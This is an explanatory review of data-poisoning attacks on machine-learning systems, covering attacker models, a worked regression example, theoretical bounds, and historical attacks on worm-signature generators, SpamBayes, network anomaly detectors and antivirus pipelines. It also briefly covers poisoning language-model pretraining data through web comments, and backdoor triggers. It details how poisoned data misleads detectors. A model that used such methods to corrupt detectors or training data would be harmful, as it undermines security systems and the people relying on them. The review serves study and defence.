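# Data poisoning: attacking machine learning through its training and test data

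## What data poisoning is and what the attacker needs

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters examples so that a machine-learning model trained or evaluated on them behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker may never see the model or touch the computer that runs it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008, and researchers have since poisoned malware detectors, image classifiers and language models. Security software is unusually exposed because spammers and malware authors write many of the examples it learns from.

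Many learning methods assume that the training examples resemble the ones the model will be given later. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) call this the stationarity assumption and point out that an attacker with some control over either set of examples can easily break it.

### From labelled examples to a decision boundary

The developer of a spam filter, for example, starts with a collection of emails, each labeled 1 for spam or 0 for legitimate mail. Software then reduces each email to features, which are measurable properties such as whether the word "watch" occurs. This step loses much of the information in the email. Barreno and colleagues imagine a sales pitch, "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!", whose words a spammer rearranges into an innocent warning to watch what you buy. A filter that checks only which words occur cannot tell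 the two messages apart.

A training algorithm next searches a family of possible rules for the one that best fits the labelled examples. In a common version, which Barreno and colleagues set out, it picks the rule f that minimises

Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f)

Here x stands for an example's features and y for its label. The loss ℓ measures how far the rule's answer is from the label, ρ penalises complicated rules, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Each training example contributes one term to the sum, regardless of who supplied it. Someone who can add or change examples can add or change terms, and so change which rule fits best.

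Poisoning can also be described geometrically. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) treat each program that a malware detector examines as a point in a space with one dimension per feature, where a feature might be a system function that the program calls. The trained classifier divides this space into a malicious region and a benign one, separated by the decision boundary. Poisoned examples shift that boundary. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), illustrates this with a classifier that uses a straight line to separate stop signs from speed-limit signs. The poisoned points rotate the line until stop signs fall on the speed-limit side.

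### One point against ten

How far the boundary moves depends on where the poisoned examples lie as well as on how many there are. A straight line through the origin, y = wx, is enough to show it. The method of least squares chooses the slope w that makes the sum of squared errors, Σ(y − wx)², as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = Σxy / Σx²

Suppose ten clean points all lie at (1, 1). Both sums equal 10, so the slope is 1. An attacker then adds one point at (10, −10). The numerator falls by 100 to −90, the denominator rises by 100 to 110, and the slope becomes about −0.82. If the sign of the prediction stands for yes or no, this one point out of eleven has flipped every answer.

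The table compares this with attacks that use only points at (1, −1). The poison count is the number of added points, and the poison rate is their share of all the training data.

| Added points | Poison rate | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10/10 = 1 |
| 1 at (10, −10) | 9% | −90/110 ≈ −0.82 |
| 10 at (1, −1) | 50% | 0/20 = 0 |
| 11 at (1, −1) | 52% | −1/21 ≈ −0.05 |
| 100 at (1, −1) | 91% | −90/110 ≈ −0.82 |

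The single distant point affects the fitted line as much as a hundred of the nearer ones would. Statisticians call this influence leverage. For a line through the origin, a point's leverage is its x² divided by Σx², so the attacker's point has a leverage of 100/110, or 91%, while each clean point has less than 1%.

Limits on inputs take this power away. If the system accepts only x = 1 and labels between −1 and 1, the attacker needs more than ten points at (1, −1) to change the sign, which means a majority of the data. Both limits are necessary. If x is fixed at 1 but the label is free, a single point at (1, −11) is enough. If labels must be 1 or −1 but x is free, a single point with label −1 and x above 10 is enough. A point's influence depends on the size of its product xy, so if the system caps that size at B, the attacker needs more than 10/B points.

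Real systems differ in this way. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) compares SpamBayes, a spam filter with public source code, with a detector of abnormal traffic on the Abilene backbone network. SpamBayes recorded only whether a word occurred, so an attacker could not change any one feature by much. The traffic detector had only 54 features, each measuring the volume on one network link, and an attacker could change a few of them drastically, up to the physical capacity of the links. SpamBayes was still vulnerable because one email can contain many words and so shift many features at once.

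The worked example makes the attack look easier than it is, because a developer who plots the data will notice a point at (10, −10) far from a cluster at (1, 1). An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to use less extreme points, and more of them. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) treats this choice as a trade-off between effort, detectability and success.

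Huang and colleagues call adding a few points the insertion model and contrast it with an alteration model, in which the attacker can change any or all of the data but only to a limited degree. For instance, lowering all ten honest labels by 0.1 reduces the slope only to 0.9. It is natural to ask how many examples the attacker needs under the insertion model and how large a change they need under the alteration model.

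### How outsiders' data gets into training

Developers rarely produce all their own training data. Cinà and colleagues note that many organisations lack the time and money to collect and label examples, so they use outside sources they cannot vouch for.

Users are one such source. A mail provider can treat a user's spam report as a label, and Huang and colleagues warn that many users of a web-based mail service may be malicious and mislabel messages. Systems that learn from conversation have the same weakness. Microsoft designed its chatbot Tay to learn language from the people who talked to it, and Tay learned offensive statements.

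Security companies train models on shared samples. Attackers can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform, but they don't control the labels, which come from antivirus signatures or another outside process. NIST gives this as a realistic setting for poisoning. Live traffic can also serve as training data. *WAPP* (2026) describes a web application firewall that learns its rules from the requests it observes, so any visitor could contribute to its training data.

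Language models learn largely from web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who only posts comments on other people's sites. This attacker cannot choose which pages a crawler collects or which ones pass the developer's filters. Graf et al. estimate that on about 0.13% of crawled pages, an attacker could post a comment that would reach the final training text.

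Developers also pay contractors to gather or label examples, and some hand over the entire training job. A contractor who supplies only data has about the same power as the other outsiders, but one who runs the training can change the model itself.

### Access, knowledge and influence

Model access is the ability to read or change a model's parameters (the numbers set during training), or to send the model queries and see its answers. Knowledge is what the attacker knows about the system's features, learning algorithm and training data. Influence is the ability to add examples to that data or change existing ones. An attacker can have any of these without the others. A customer who queries a commercial malware detector has access but may not know which features it uses. Someone who has only read a paper describing a spam filter has knowledge but neither access nor influence. A person whose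 comments end up in a web crawl has influence but may not know which companies will train on them.

Poisoning strictly requires only influence over what the model is trained on. The attacker whom Graf and colleagues consider has no access to the training code, the infrastructure, the data or the model's parameters. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) similarly assumes that an attacker targeting image classifiers can alter training data but nothing else. In one version of the attack in *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), the attacker contributes only a small set of samples to the training data, but must also query the finished model to collect the private records they are after.

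Writers often conflate an attacker's access with the attacker's knowledge. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, explains attacker knowledge in terms of the attacker's "access level". NIST lists control of training data, control of the model and query access as separate capabilities, and treats knowledge under its own heading. The distinction is useful because saying that an attacker needs no access doesn't specify how much the attacker must know.

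Many published attacks assume that the attacker knows a great deal. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) assumes an attacker who has the training data, the architecture and the parameter values at every step of training. Barreno and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the learning algorithm and, in many cases, something about the training set. Such assumptions are reasonable because a worst case is the right test for a defence, and security engineers have long held that a system should not depend on secrets that may leak. But a success rate from such an experiment is closer to an upper limit on what an outsider would achieve than to a prediction of it.

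"Black-box" attacks, in which the attacker cannot see inside the system, require less knowledge but still some. Cinà and colleagues found that most poisoning attacks of this type rely on a surrogate model, which the attacker trains as a stand-in for the victim's. Biggio and Roli, in *Wild Patterns* (2018), argue that an attacker always has some knowledge of the system. The attacker knows what task it performs, and so roughly what data it learned from, and also needs some idea of the kind of features it uses. For example, code that never runs will have no effect on a detector that watches programs while they run.

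Suciu and colleagues measured how much incomplete knowledge reduces an attacker's success. They simulated 1,717 attacks in which crafted Android apps, each labelled benign, were added to a malware detector's training set so that it would pass one particular malicious app. With full knowledge, the attack succeeded 50% of the time. Success fell to 3% when the attacker knew only 20% of the features, and to 12% when the attacker knew 60%. The attacker would not have noticed the failures, because more than three-quarters of these attacks appeared to work on the surrogate model. Success also fell, to 32%, when an attacker with full knowledge could change only the features drawn from an app's manifest file, about 40% of the total.

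Secrecy did not help against an attack on an image classifier, though. The attack succeeded 63% to 71% of the time when part of each image was hidden from the attacker, compared with 70% when the attacker saw everything. An attacker who knows almost nothing can still try label flipping, which means supplying examples with wrong labels. NIST describes it as a simple black-box strategy, but one that may need a large share of poisoned examples to make a model generally unreliable.

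### The three axes, and what poisoning is not

Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, sorted attacks on learning systems along three axes. The first separates causative attacks, which influence what the system learns through its training data, from exploratory attacks, which exploit mistakes the trained model already makes. The second separates integrity attacks, which get hostile input accepted, from availability attacks, which usually work by getting legitimate input refused. The third runs from targeted attacks, aimed at one particular input, to indiscriminate attacks, which can succeed on any of a broad class of inputs. All of their examples concern a spam filter.

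| | Causative | Exploratory |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity, targeted | The filter learns to pass one planned spam message | A spammer rewords one message until it passes |
| Integrity, indiscriminate | The filter learns to pass at least one of many variants | A spammer alters many campaigns to see which pass |
| Availability, targeted | The filter learns to block one legitimate message | Replies to forged mail flood one person's inbox |
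| Availability, indiscriminate | The filter learns to block much ordinary mail | Replies to forged mail flood inboxes across an organisation |

The meanings of these terms have since changed. Huang and colleagues, several of them from the same group, broadened availability to cover errors of both kinds when there are enough to make the system unusable, and added privacy violations as another type of harm. NIST and the survey by Cinà and colleagues define an availability attack as one that makes a model generally unreliable, and a targeted attack as one that makes it wrong about particular chosen inputs. Poisoning a filter so that it blocks one rival merchant's email is therefore an availability attack in the Berkeley terms but a targeted attack as NIST and Cinà and colleagues use the terms.

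Data poisoning is a causative attack, whereas evasion, the best-known exploratory attack, alters an input so that an already trained model misjudges it. Suciu and colleagues describe evasion as moving the input across the decision boundary and poisoning as moving the boundary past the input. Poisoning can therefore cause errors on inputs that the attacker cannot edit. For example, a developer who wants a malware detector to block a competitor's harmless app cannot rewrite that app, but may be able to add samples to the detector's training data. *SAGE* (2026) points out that the effect can also be long-lasting, since the error is in the model.

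NIST also distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters directly. A supplier might hide malicious code in a model before delivering it. The other common setting is federated learning, in which many participants train on their own machines and send updates to a central server. A dishonest participant can send any update they choose, without having to find data that would produce it. An attacker who controls only data depends on the victim's training procedure to produce the desired result from that data.

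### Two meanings of test data

"Test data" can mean evaluation data, the examples a developer uses to score a model, usually before release. It can also mean inputs in use, the data the model handles once people rely on it. NIST uses "testing" in both senses.

Evasion attacks change the inputs to a trained model and leave the model itself unchanged. Backdoor attacks are a type of poisoning that also relies on changed inputs. During training, the attacker makes the model learn a response to a chosen pattern, called the trigger, and later puts that pattern into an input.

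Changing evaluation data alters only a model's score. NIST and most other writers reserve "poisoning" for the training stage, but the score is one of the main ways a developer would notice that something had gone wrong during training. NIST observes that availability attacks usually show up as a large drop in standard performance measures. Someone who also supplied the evaluation examples could hide that drop or make the worse of two models look better.

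## Worm signatures and spam filters, 1988 to 2010

Theorists studied hostile training data about twenty years before anyone showed how to mislead a security system with it. In 1985, Leslie Valiant asked what happens to a learning algorithm if an adversary corrupts some of its training examples. In 1988, Kearns and Li calculated how much corruption an algorithm can tolerate in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*.

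### A limit for every algorithm

In Kearns and Li's model, each training example is honest with probability 1 − β. With probability β, an adversary replaces it with anything at all, including an example that would never occur naturally. The algorithm must find a rule whose error on clean data is below e, both for positive examples (spam, say) and for negative ones. Kearns and Li proved that no algorithm can guarantee this unless

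β < e/(1 + e)

For an error below 10%, the malicious share has to stay under 9.1%. For an error below 1%, it has to stay under 0.99%.

The proof constructs two situations that produce identical training data. Suppose one user regards newsletters as spam and event invitations as legitimate, another user regards them the opposite way, and the two agree about all other mail. Of every 100 honest spam examples from the first user, 10 are newsletters, and the adversary adds 10 invitations labelled as spam. Of every 100 from the second user, 10 are invitations, and the adversary adds 10 newsletters. In both cases the algorithm receives 90 undisputed emails, 10 newsletters and 10 invitations, all labelled as spam. The adversary treats the legitimate examples in the same way. Because the training data is the same for both users, any rule will misjudge a tenth of the spam or a tenth of the legitimate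 mail for at least one of them. The adversary supplied 10 of every 110 examples, or 9.1%.

More data does not raise this limit, because the extra data would be just as ambiguous. When the malicious share is below the limit, more data does help, but the amount needed grows quickly as the share approaches the limit. *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* shows that the main term in this amount is proportional to e/Δ², where Δ is the distance to the limit, so halving the distance quadruples that term.

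The bound assumes an adversary who knows the correct rule, the distribution of the data and the algorithm's internal state, and who has unlimited computing power. It also concerns guarantees that must hold for every distribution of the data, so a filter for users who agree about nearly everything might tolerate a larger malicious share. But a share below the limit doesn't make any particular filter safe. Kearns and Li showed that if β is below e/4 and there is enough data, a rule that disagrees with close to the fewest possible training examples will reach error e, but finding such a rule may take an impractical amount of computation.

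Random errors do much less damage than deliberate ones. If chance alone flips the labels and the examples stay intact, some algorithms can tolerate any error rate below one half. Theorists still distinguish benign noise from adversarial noise, as in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025). An engineer who tests a system only with random errors can therefore greatly overestimate how much deliberate corruption it will withstand.

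### Decoy traffic against worm signatures

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network. Firewalls can block a known worm by its signature, a pattern of bytes that identifies it, but analysts could not write signatures as fast as worms spread. In 2005 James Newsome, Brad Karp and Dawn Song published Polygraph, a system that automatically wrote signatures for polymorphic worms, which scramble most of their code in each new copy.

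Even a polymorphic worm needs a few fixed bytes to exploit its victim's software. Polygraph searched for them by comparing a pool of suspicious traffic with a pool of innocent traffic. Its simplest kind of signature, a conjunction, listed every string that all the suspicious samples shared and matched only traffic that contained the whole list. Another kind also required the strings to appear in a fixed order. Bayes signatures instead gave higher scores to strings that were more concentrated in suspicious traffic, and matched traffic whose total score passed a threshold.

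Polygraph's developers expected some harmless traffic to end up in the suspicious pool, and reported that the system still worked when such noise made up 80% of the pool. In 2006, Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues showed in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* that an attacker who designs the noise can mislead the system with much less of it.

In one attack on Polygraph, the worm sent a harmless decoy with each copy of itself. The decoy lacked the worm's fixed bytes but shared some random strings with that copy. Many systems flagged traffic as suspicious based on its origin or destination, so they collected the worm and the decoy together. To separate worms from noise, Polygraph grouped samples whose shared strings were rarest in innocent traffic. The random strings were rarer than the worm's fixed bytes, so Polygraph tended to group each copy with its own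 decoy instead of with other copies. The resulting signature described strings that later copies would not contain.

Against the Bayes signatures, the decoys instead carried overlapping fragments of a phrase that occurred in 5% to 20% of normal web requests. Each fragment acquired its own score, and a legitimate request containing the whole phrase received all of these scores, so its total was higher than the worm's. In one test, any threshold low enough to catch even one copy of the worm also blocked at least 11.7% of legitimate requests.

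Perdisci and colleagues simulated the attack with two choices of phrases, running it 45 times with one and 20 times with the other. The table shows how often Polygraph failed to produce a useful signature. Each range spans the results for the two choices.

| Decoys per worm copy | Noise in the pool | Conjunction | Ordered strings | Bayes | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 65–73% | 40–60% | 90–100% | 20–44% |
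| 2 | 67% | 89–95% | 73–90% | 100% | 62–85% |

Perdisci and colleagues concluded that 50% noise could defeat Polygraph most of the time. This matches most of their results for single kinds of signature. But a defender could use all three kinds, and with one decoy per worm copy, at least one useful signature survived in more than half of the runs. They ran the experiment on their own reconstruction of Polygraph because the original software was not public.

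### Correct labels, misleading features

The decoys worked because harmless traffic entered a pool that was supposed to contain attacks. A more careful collector could keep decoys out by running the vulnerable program on each sample and checking whether the sample takes control of it. Newsome, Karp and Song showed in *Paragraph*, also published in 2006, that their own system would still be vulnerable even with this check. Their attacker supplies only genuine worm samples with correct labels, an approach researchers later extended to image classifiers as clean-label poisoning.

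The attack adds red herrings, which are strings that do nothing for the worm. Suppose there are α possible red herrings and each copy of the worm includes each of them with probability p. After Polygraph has collected s copies, the chance that a particular red herring has appeared in all of them is p^s. About αp^s red herrings will therefore enter a conjunction signature. A new copy matches the signature only if it contains every one of these, so the expected share of copies that the signature misses is

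1 − p^(αp^s)

If p is too low, few red herrings enter the signature, and if it is too high, nearly every new copy contains the red herrings that did. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the attacker does best with p = e^(−1/s), where e here is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718.

With 400 red herrings and 100 collected samples, the best p is e^(−0.01), or about 0.99, and p^s is e^(−1), or about 0.37. The signature therefore contains about 147 red herrings. A new copy has a 99% chance of containing each one but only a 23% chance of containing them all. The signature misses 77% of new copies, even though Polygraph learned it from 100 correctly labelled examples of the worm.

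Further samples weaken the attack. With p still at 0.99, the formula gives a miss rate of 42% after 200 samples and less than 3% after 500. An attacker who wants a longer delay can choose a higher p, but this produces fewer misses early on. Newsome and colleagues tested the formula with a real web server exploit, hiding 400 red herrings in padding that the exploit needed anyway. The measured miss rates agreed with the formula.

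They also described a version in which every copy of the worm starts with all the red herrings and the attacker removes one each time a new signature appears. Each signature is then out of date as soon as the defender deploys it, and the worm completely escapes detection until Polygraph has collected as many samples as there were red herrings. This attack is harder to carry out because the attacker has to notice when signatures change.

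A delay of a few hundred samples is serious because the worm keeps spreading. Newsome and colleagues modelled a worm that tries internet addresses at random, with a million vulnerable computers and 1,000 addresses under observation. Between one observed sample and the next, the worm infects about one in 1,000 of the remaining vulnerable computers. If Polygraph needs five samples, the worm reaches 1 − 0.999^5 of the computers, or 0.5%. If it needs 400, the worm reaches 1 − 0.999^400, or 33%. Under the randomised attack, the worm reached almost as many, 30.5%. These figures understate the spread, because the model assumes that every new signature reaches every computer instantly.

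Polygraph was vulnerable partly because it put every common string into the signature. Hamsa, a rival system, stopped adding strings once a signature matched little enough innocent traffic. With 400 red herrings and 100 samples, Hamsa missed 5% of worm copies, while Polygraph missed 70%. Newsome and colleagues recommended going further and monitoring the vulnerable software as the worm attacks it, to find which bytes the exploit needs.

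Polygraph's Bayes signatures resisted the red herrings, since additional suspicious strings only raised the worm's score. They failed against a related attack in which the worm included strings from an uncommon type of legitimate traffic. Each copy of the worm contained some of these strings, but the legitimate traffic contained all of them, so it could score higher than the worm. The defender then had to block that legitimate traffic or let the worm through. Newsome and colleagues suggested that the same method might work against spam filters but did not test it.

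### Turning ordinary words into evidence of spam

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. Spammers had long disguised their messages to get them past filters. This attack instead made the filter block so much legitimate mail that its users would give up on it. According to Barreno's *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2008), the group chose this type of attack because its classification of attacks had shown that few people had studied it.

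The attacker sends emails full of ordinary words. The recipient or the organisation labels them as spam, which is correct, and SpamBayes learns that those words are signs of spam. For each word w, or more precisely each token, since the filter also counts items such as parts of the header, SpamBayes calculates

N_H·N_S(w) / (N_H·N_S(w) + N_S·N_H(w))

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training data, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are how many of those emails contain the word w. A score near 1 indicates spam, and a score near 0 indicates legitimate mail.

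Suppose the training data contain 5,000 emails of each kind and the attacker adds 100 more, all labeled as spam. The table shows the effect on three words. It leaves out a correction that SpamBayes applies to words that are rare in its training data.

| Word | Legitimate emails with it | Spam emails with it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, in the attack emails | 50 | 5, then 105 | 0.09, then 0.67 |
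| Common, in the attack emails | 1,000 | 100, then 200 | 0.09, then 0.16 |
| Rare, not in the attack emails | 50 | 5 | 0.09 before and after |

SpamBayes judges a message by up to 150 of its tokens, using those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. The rare word previously counted in the message's favour, but at 0.67 it now counts as evidence of spam. The common word still counts in the message's favour, because 100 extra appearances make little difference to a word that the filter has already seen in 1,100 emails. The attack therefore works mainly through less common words, such as names, jargon and slang.

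SpamBayes combines token scores into a message score between 0 and 1. By default it accepts a message that scores 0.15 or less, marks it as spam above 0.9, and otherwise labels it "unsure". Raising a token's score never lowers the message's score, and adding a word to an attack email does not affect the scores of other words. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should therefore include as many words as possible. Nelson and colleagues call this a dictionary attack.

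They tested it on emails from a public collection of 92,189 messages, built around the mail of the energy company Enron. The main experiment used 10,000 training emails, half of them spam, and measured errors on emails not used in training. The attacker could write the body of an email but not choose its header, and all the attack emails were labelled as spam for training. Labelling some of them as legitimate could have helped a spammer get advertisements through, and attackers later tried this against Gmail's filter.

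One version of the attack used an English dictionary of 98,568 words. Another used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, a network of discussion groups, and did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack emails, about 1% of the training data, the Usenet version made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

Kearns and Li's bound means that when 1% of the training data is malicious, no learner can guarantee an error below about 1%. SpamBayes did far worse, so most of the damage came from the way this filter learned rather than from a general limit on learning.

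The 1% figure also understates how much data the attacker supplied. Nelson and colleagues pointed out that when attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they held 6.4 to 7 times as many tokens as all the original mail. That works out to fewer than 300 tokens in an average clean email and at least 90,000 in an attack email. A length limit would have stopped these messages. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that a defender might check emails' size or vocabulary and thought an attacker could adapt, but they did not test how well shorter emails would work.

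### Blocking one chosen message

An attacker who knows roughly what a particular email will say can block it with less effort. For example, a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid could send the customer spam containing the names of the competitor, its products and its staff. In this focused attack, the filter learns to associate the words of the expected message with spam, while most other mail still gets through.

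Nelson and colleagues chose 20 legitimate emails as targets and trained SpamBayes on 5,000 clean messages plus the attack emails. With 300 attack emails, equal to 6% of the clean set, an attacker who guessed 30% of the target's words changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker kept the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. With only 100 attack emails and half the words guessed correctly, the rate was 32%.

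Partial knowledge was enough because the attack raised the scores of guessed words much more than it lowered the scores of other words. In the table above, for instance, the score of the rare word that the attacker left out falls only from 0.091 to 0.089. These success rates are rough, however, because with only 20 targets, each email accounts for five percentage points.

The focused attack needs a larger share of the messages than the dictionary attack but far fewer words per message. It is also harder to notice, because a user may never learn that a particular email failed to arrive.

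### Testing each email before training on it

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which measures how much each new email harms the filter. The system draws 20 training emails and 50 validation emails at random from its existing collection. It trains one filter on the 20 emails alone and another on the 20 plus the new one, then compares their mistakes on the validation emails. It repeats this five times with fresh samples and rejects the new email if the average harm is too great.

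The test used 120 ordinary spam emails and seven versions of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. On average, each attack email caused the filter to misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate emails, while each ordinary spam email caused at most 4.4 extra errors. A threshold between these values caught all the attack emails without rejecting any ordinary ones.

The experiment's small size made the attack easy to see, because one new email among 20 has far more influence than one among 10,000. Even ordinary spam sometimes reduced the filter's correct decisions by 4.4 on about 25 legitimate validation emails, which suggests that filters trained on so few messages are unstable. An attacker could divide the dictionary among many shorter emails, each less harmful on its own. Nelson and colleagues described the results as preliminary and planned larger tests.

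RONI failed completely against the focused attack because it can detect only harm that shows up in the validation emails, and the focused attack targets a message that has not arrived yet. Any defence that looks for a drop in overall accuracy has the same problem.

They also tried adjusting the two thresholds to fit the poisoned scores. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so spam might still score higher than legitimate mail. With adjusted thresholds, SpamBayes never marked legitimate mail as spam. But even when attack emails made up only 1% of the training data, it labelled almost all spam as "unsure", and users would have had to sort through that mail themselves.

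### Moving the boundary of normal traffic

Worm signature generators and spam filters learn from examples of both attacks and harmless data. An anomaly detector learns only what normal activity looks like and raises an alarm when something departs from it. Because normal activity changes, operators regularly retrain these detectors on recent data. A patient attacker can use this retraining to make the detector accept increasingly unusual behaviour.

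Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues demonstrated this with data from the Abilene network in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008). The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Normal traffic on the network's links varied mainly along four such directions, so the detector raised an alarm when traffic lay too far outside them.

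The attacker in this study plans to flood a target with traffic along one route through the network. In the week before the attack, a compromised node sends extra traffic of widely varying volume along the same route. PCA fits the directions in which traffic varies most, so the model becomes more likely to treat changes along that route as normal. When trained on clean data, the detector missed 4% of floods. Adding an average of 4% to the traffic on the affected links doubled the miss rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%.

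A slower attack was more effective. When the attacker increased the extra traffic by 5% from week to week over three weeks, the detector missed half of the floods. Rubinstein and colleagues named this strategy "Boiling Frog". Each week's model had learned from the previous week's poisoned data, so the next increase looked less unusual. Keeping more than four directions in the model did not help the defender. *Antidote*, a later paper by the group (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), introduced a defence that replaces standard PCA with a version less sensitive to extreme values.

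Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, worked out exactly how far an attacker can push a simpler detector in this way. The detector stores the average of past data and accepts anything within a distance r of it. The attacker wants it to accept an exploit that lies outside this radius. The best strategy is to keep submitting points at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the exploit, so that each one pulls the average a little closer to the exploit.

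How far the attacker can move the average depends on how the detector forgets old data. Let n be the number of points the detector starts with, i the number the attacker adds, and D the distance the average moves, measured in units of the radius r. If the detector keeps all its data, D is at most ln(1 + i/n). If new points reduce the influence of old ones so that the effective amount of data stays at n, D is i/n. With n = 1,000, moving the average by three radii takes about 19,000 points in the first case and 3,000 in the second.

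That difference almost disappears over short distances. The 20 types of web exploit that Kloft and Laskov examined lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii beyond the boundary. For the most distant one, the formulas give about 196 points if the detector keeps all its old data and 179 if it discards some. Keeping old data would therefore have offered little protection against these exploits.

Honest traffic protects the detector better. If the attacker supplies a fraction ν of the incoming data, honest points continually pull the average back towards its starting position. The two forces balance when

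D = ν/(1 − ν)

On average, the attacker cannot move the detector beyond this point, no matter how long the attack lasts. To reach a given D, the attacker must control more than D/(1 + D) of the traffic. This threshold has the same form as Kearns and Li's bound because both depend on the ratio of malicious examples to honest ones.

Kloft and Laskov tested the prediction on 2,950 normal requests to a real web server. For one exploit the formula gave a critical share of 15.2%, and in simulation the attack succeeded at 16% and failed at 14%. Across the 20 types of exploit, the critical share ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. An attacker might reach such a share on a quiet site but would find it much harder on a busy one.

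The calculation assumes that the attacker knows the detector and all its training data, which makes the attack easier. It also assumes that honest traffic keeps the same average and that the detector accepts all of it, which makes the attack harder. If honest traffic drifts in the direction the attacker wants, the attacker needs to send less traffic.

Later work studied the poisoning of neural networks that monitor industrial equipment. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, examined detectors that keep learning while in use. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, considered an attacker who has taken over some of a plant's sensors and can feed the detector false readings during retraining.

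## Shared malware samples and the security industry, 2009 to 2018

By 2010, antivirus companies were receiving tens of thousands of suspicious files a day, too many for analysts to examine by hand. They automated much of the work and relied on each other for the rest by licensing competitors' detection engines, exchanging malware samples and using VirusTotal. This website scans uploaded files with many antivirus products and sends samples to companies whose products may have missed a threat. Anyone could upload a file, and a company that received it might label it by copying a competitor's verdict. An attacker could therefore try to poison the data used by commercial products, as researchers had done to Polygraph and SpamBayes in experiments.

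### Twenty harmless files

In 2009, a German computer magazine tested how far a wrong label would spread. It created a harmless file, asked the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab to flag it as malicious, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners on the site flagged the file.

Kaspersky Lab repeated the experiment for journalists visiting Moscow in January 2010 and described it in Securelist's *On the way to better testing*. The company created 20 harmless files, added a fake detection for ten of them and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal several times. After ten days, as many as 14 other companies were flagging the ten files. Kaspersky Lab acknowledged that some of these detections probably came from aggressive heuristics (general rules for spotting suspicious files) rather than from copying. The post gives no results for the other ten files, which could have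 shown how often this happened.

ESET, a competitor whose product had not flagged the files, thought the experiment exaggerated the problem. Its researchers pointed out in WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) that several companies had flagged only one or two files. They also mentioned a report that at least two products had begun to flag a trivial "hello world" program built with the same compiler and settings. If the experiment caused this, the fake labels had affected a program that nobody had mislabelled.

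Kaspersky Lab blamed the copying on product tests. Magazines preferred cheap tests with hundreds of thousands of files. Testers could verify only some of the files and labelled the rest partly by checking which scanners flagged them. A scanner that correctly ignored a harmless file could then lose marks because competing scanners had flagged it, so a company could improve its score by copying a wrong label. ESET's researchers replied that changing the type of test would not help unless testers also validated their samples. The two companies soon agreed, in Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, that false alarms could spread from one vendor to another and bias comparative tests.

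### The attack on Microsoft

On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software wrongly flagged a Brother printer installer, an Epson program and a file utility. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) gives the company's explanation that someone had poisoned its automated systems with hundreds of crafted files the day before. The false alarms affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft took up to eight hours to correct them.

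The crafted files were harmless programs into which someone had inserted fragments of the patterns that antivirus products search for. According to the slides for *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013), Microsoft's software mistook such files for disguised malware and generated signatures for them. At least one signature was based on code from the harmless part of a file, so it also matched clean software. The inserted fragments produced the wrong label, so the attacker did not have to persuade anyone to mislabel a file by hand. The rest of the file determined what the system learned from it.

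Microsoft already had large lists of clean files, checks on new signatures and live monitoring for false alarms. These helped the company recover from the attack but did not prevent it.

A second wave, of about 2,000 junk files, began in late April. The files were apparently meant to make Microsoft write signatures that would also match unrelated programs, and they nearly caused another false alarm. Many companies shared the junk files with each other and flagged them. Two crafted files reached the August test set of AV-Test, an independent laboratory, so companies had a reason to flag files that no customer had encountered.

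Microsoft responded by training its systems to recognise crafted clean files and by using narrower signatures for them. It also asked companies that shared samples to state where the samples came from. According to Microsoft figures reposted by Secure Hunter (2014), one more crafted file in December 2013 still raised the impact of its incorrect detections from about one in a million to one in 100,000.

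### The allegations against Kaspersky Lab

Other companies described similar attacks. In *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, Eugene Kaspersky (2015), co-founder of Kaspersky Lab, wrote that his company had received several dozen copies of programs belonging to the gaming platform Steam, the Russian internet company Mail.ru and the Chinese messaging service QQ. Someone had added malicious code to each copy, and the company's systems stored the copies as malware. In November 2012, Kaspersky Lab's products mistakenly flagged updates of the genuine programs because the updates closely resembled the stored copies.

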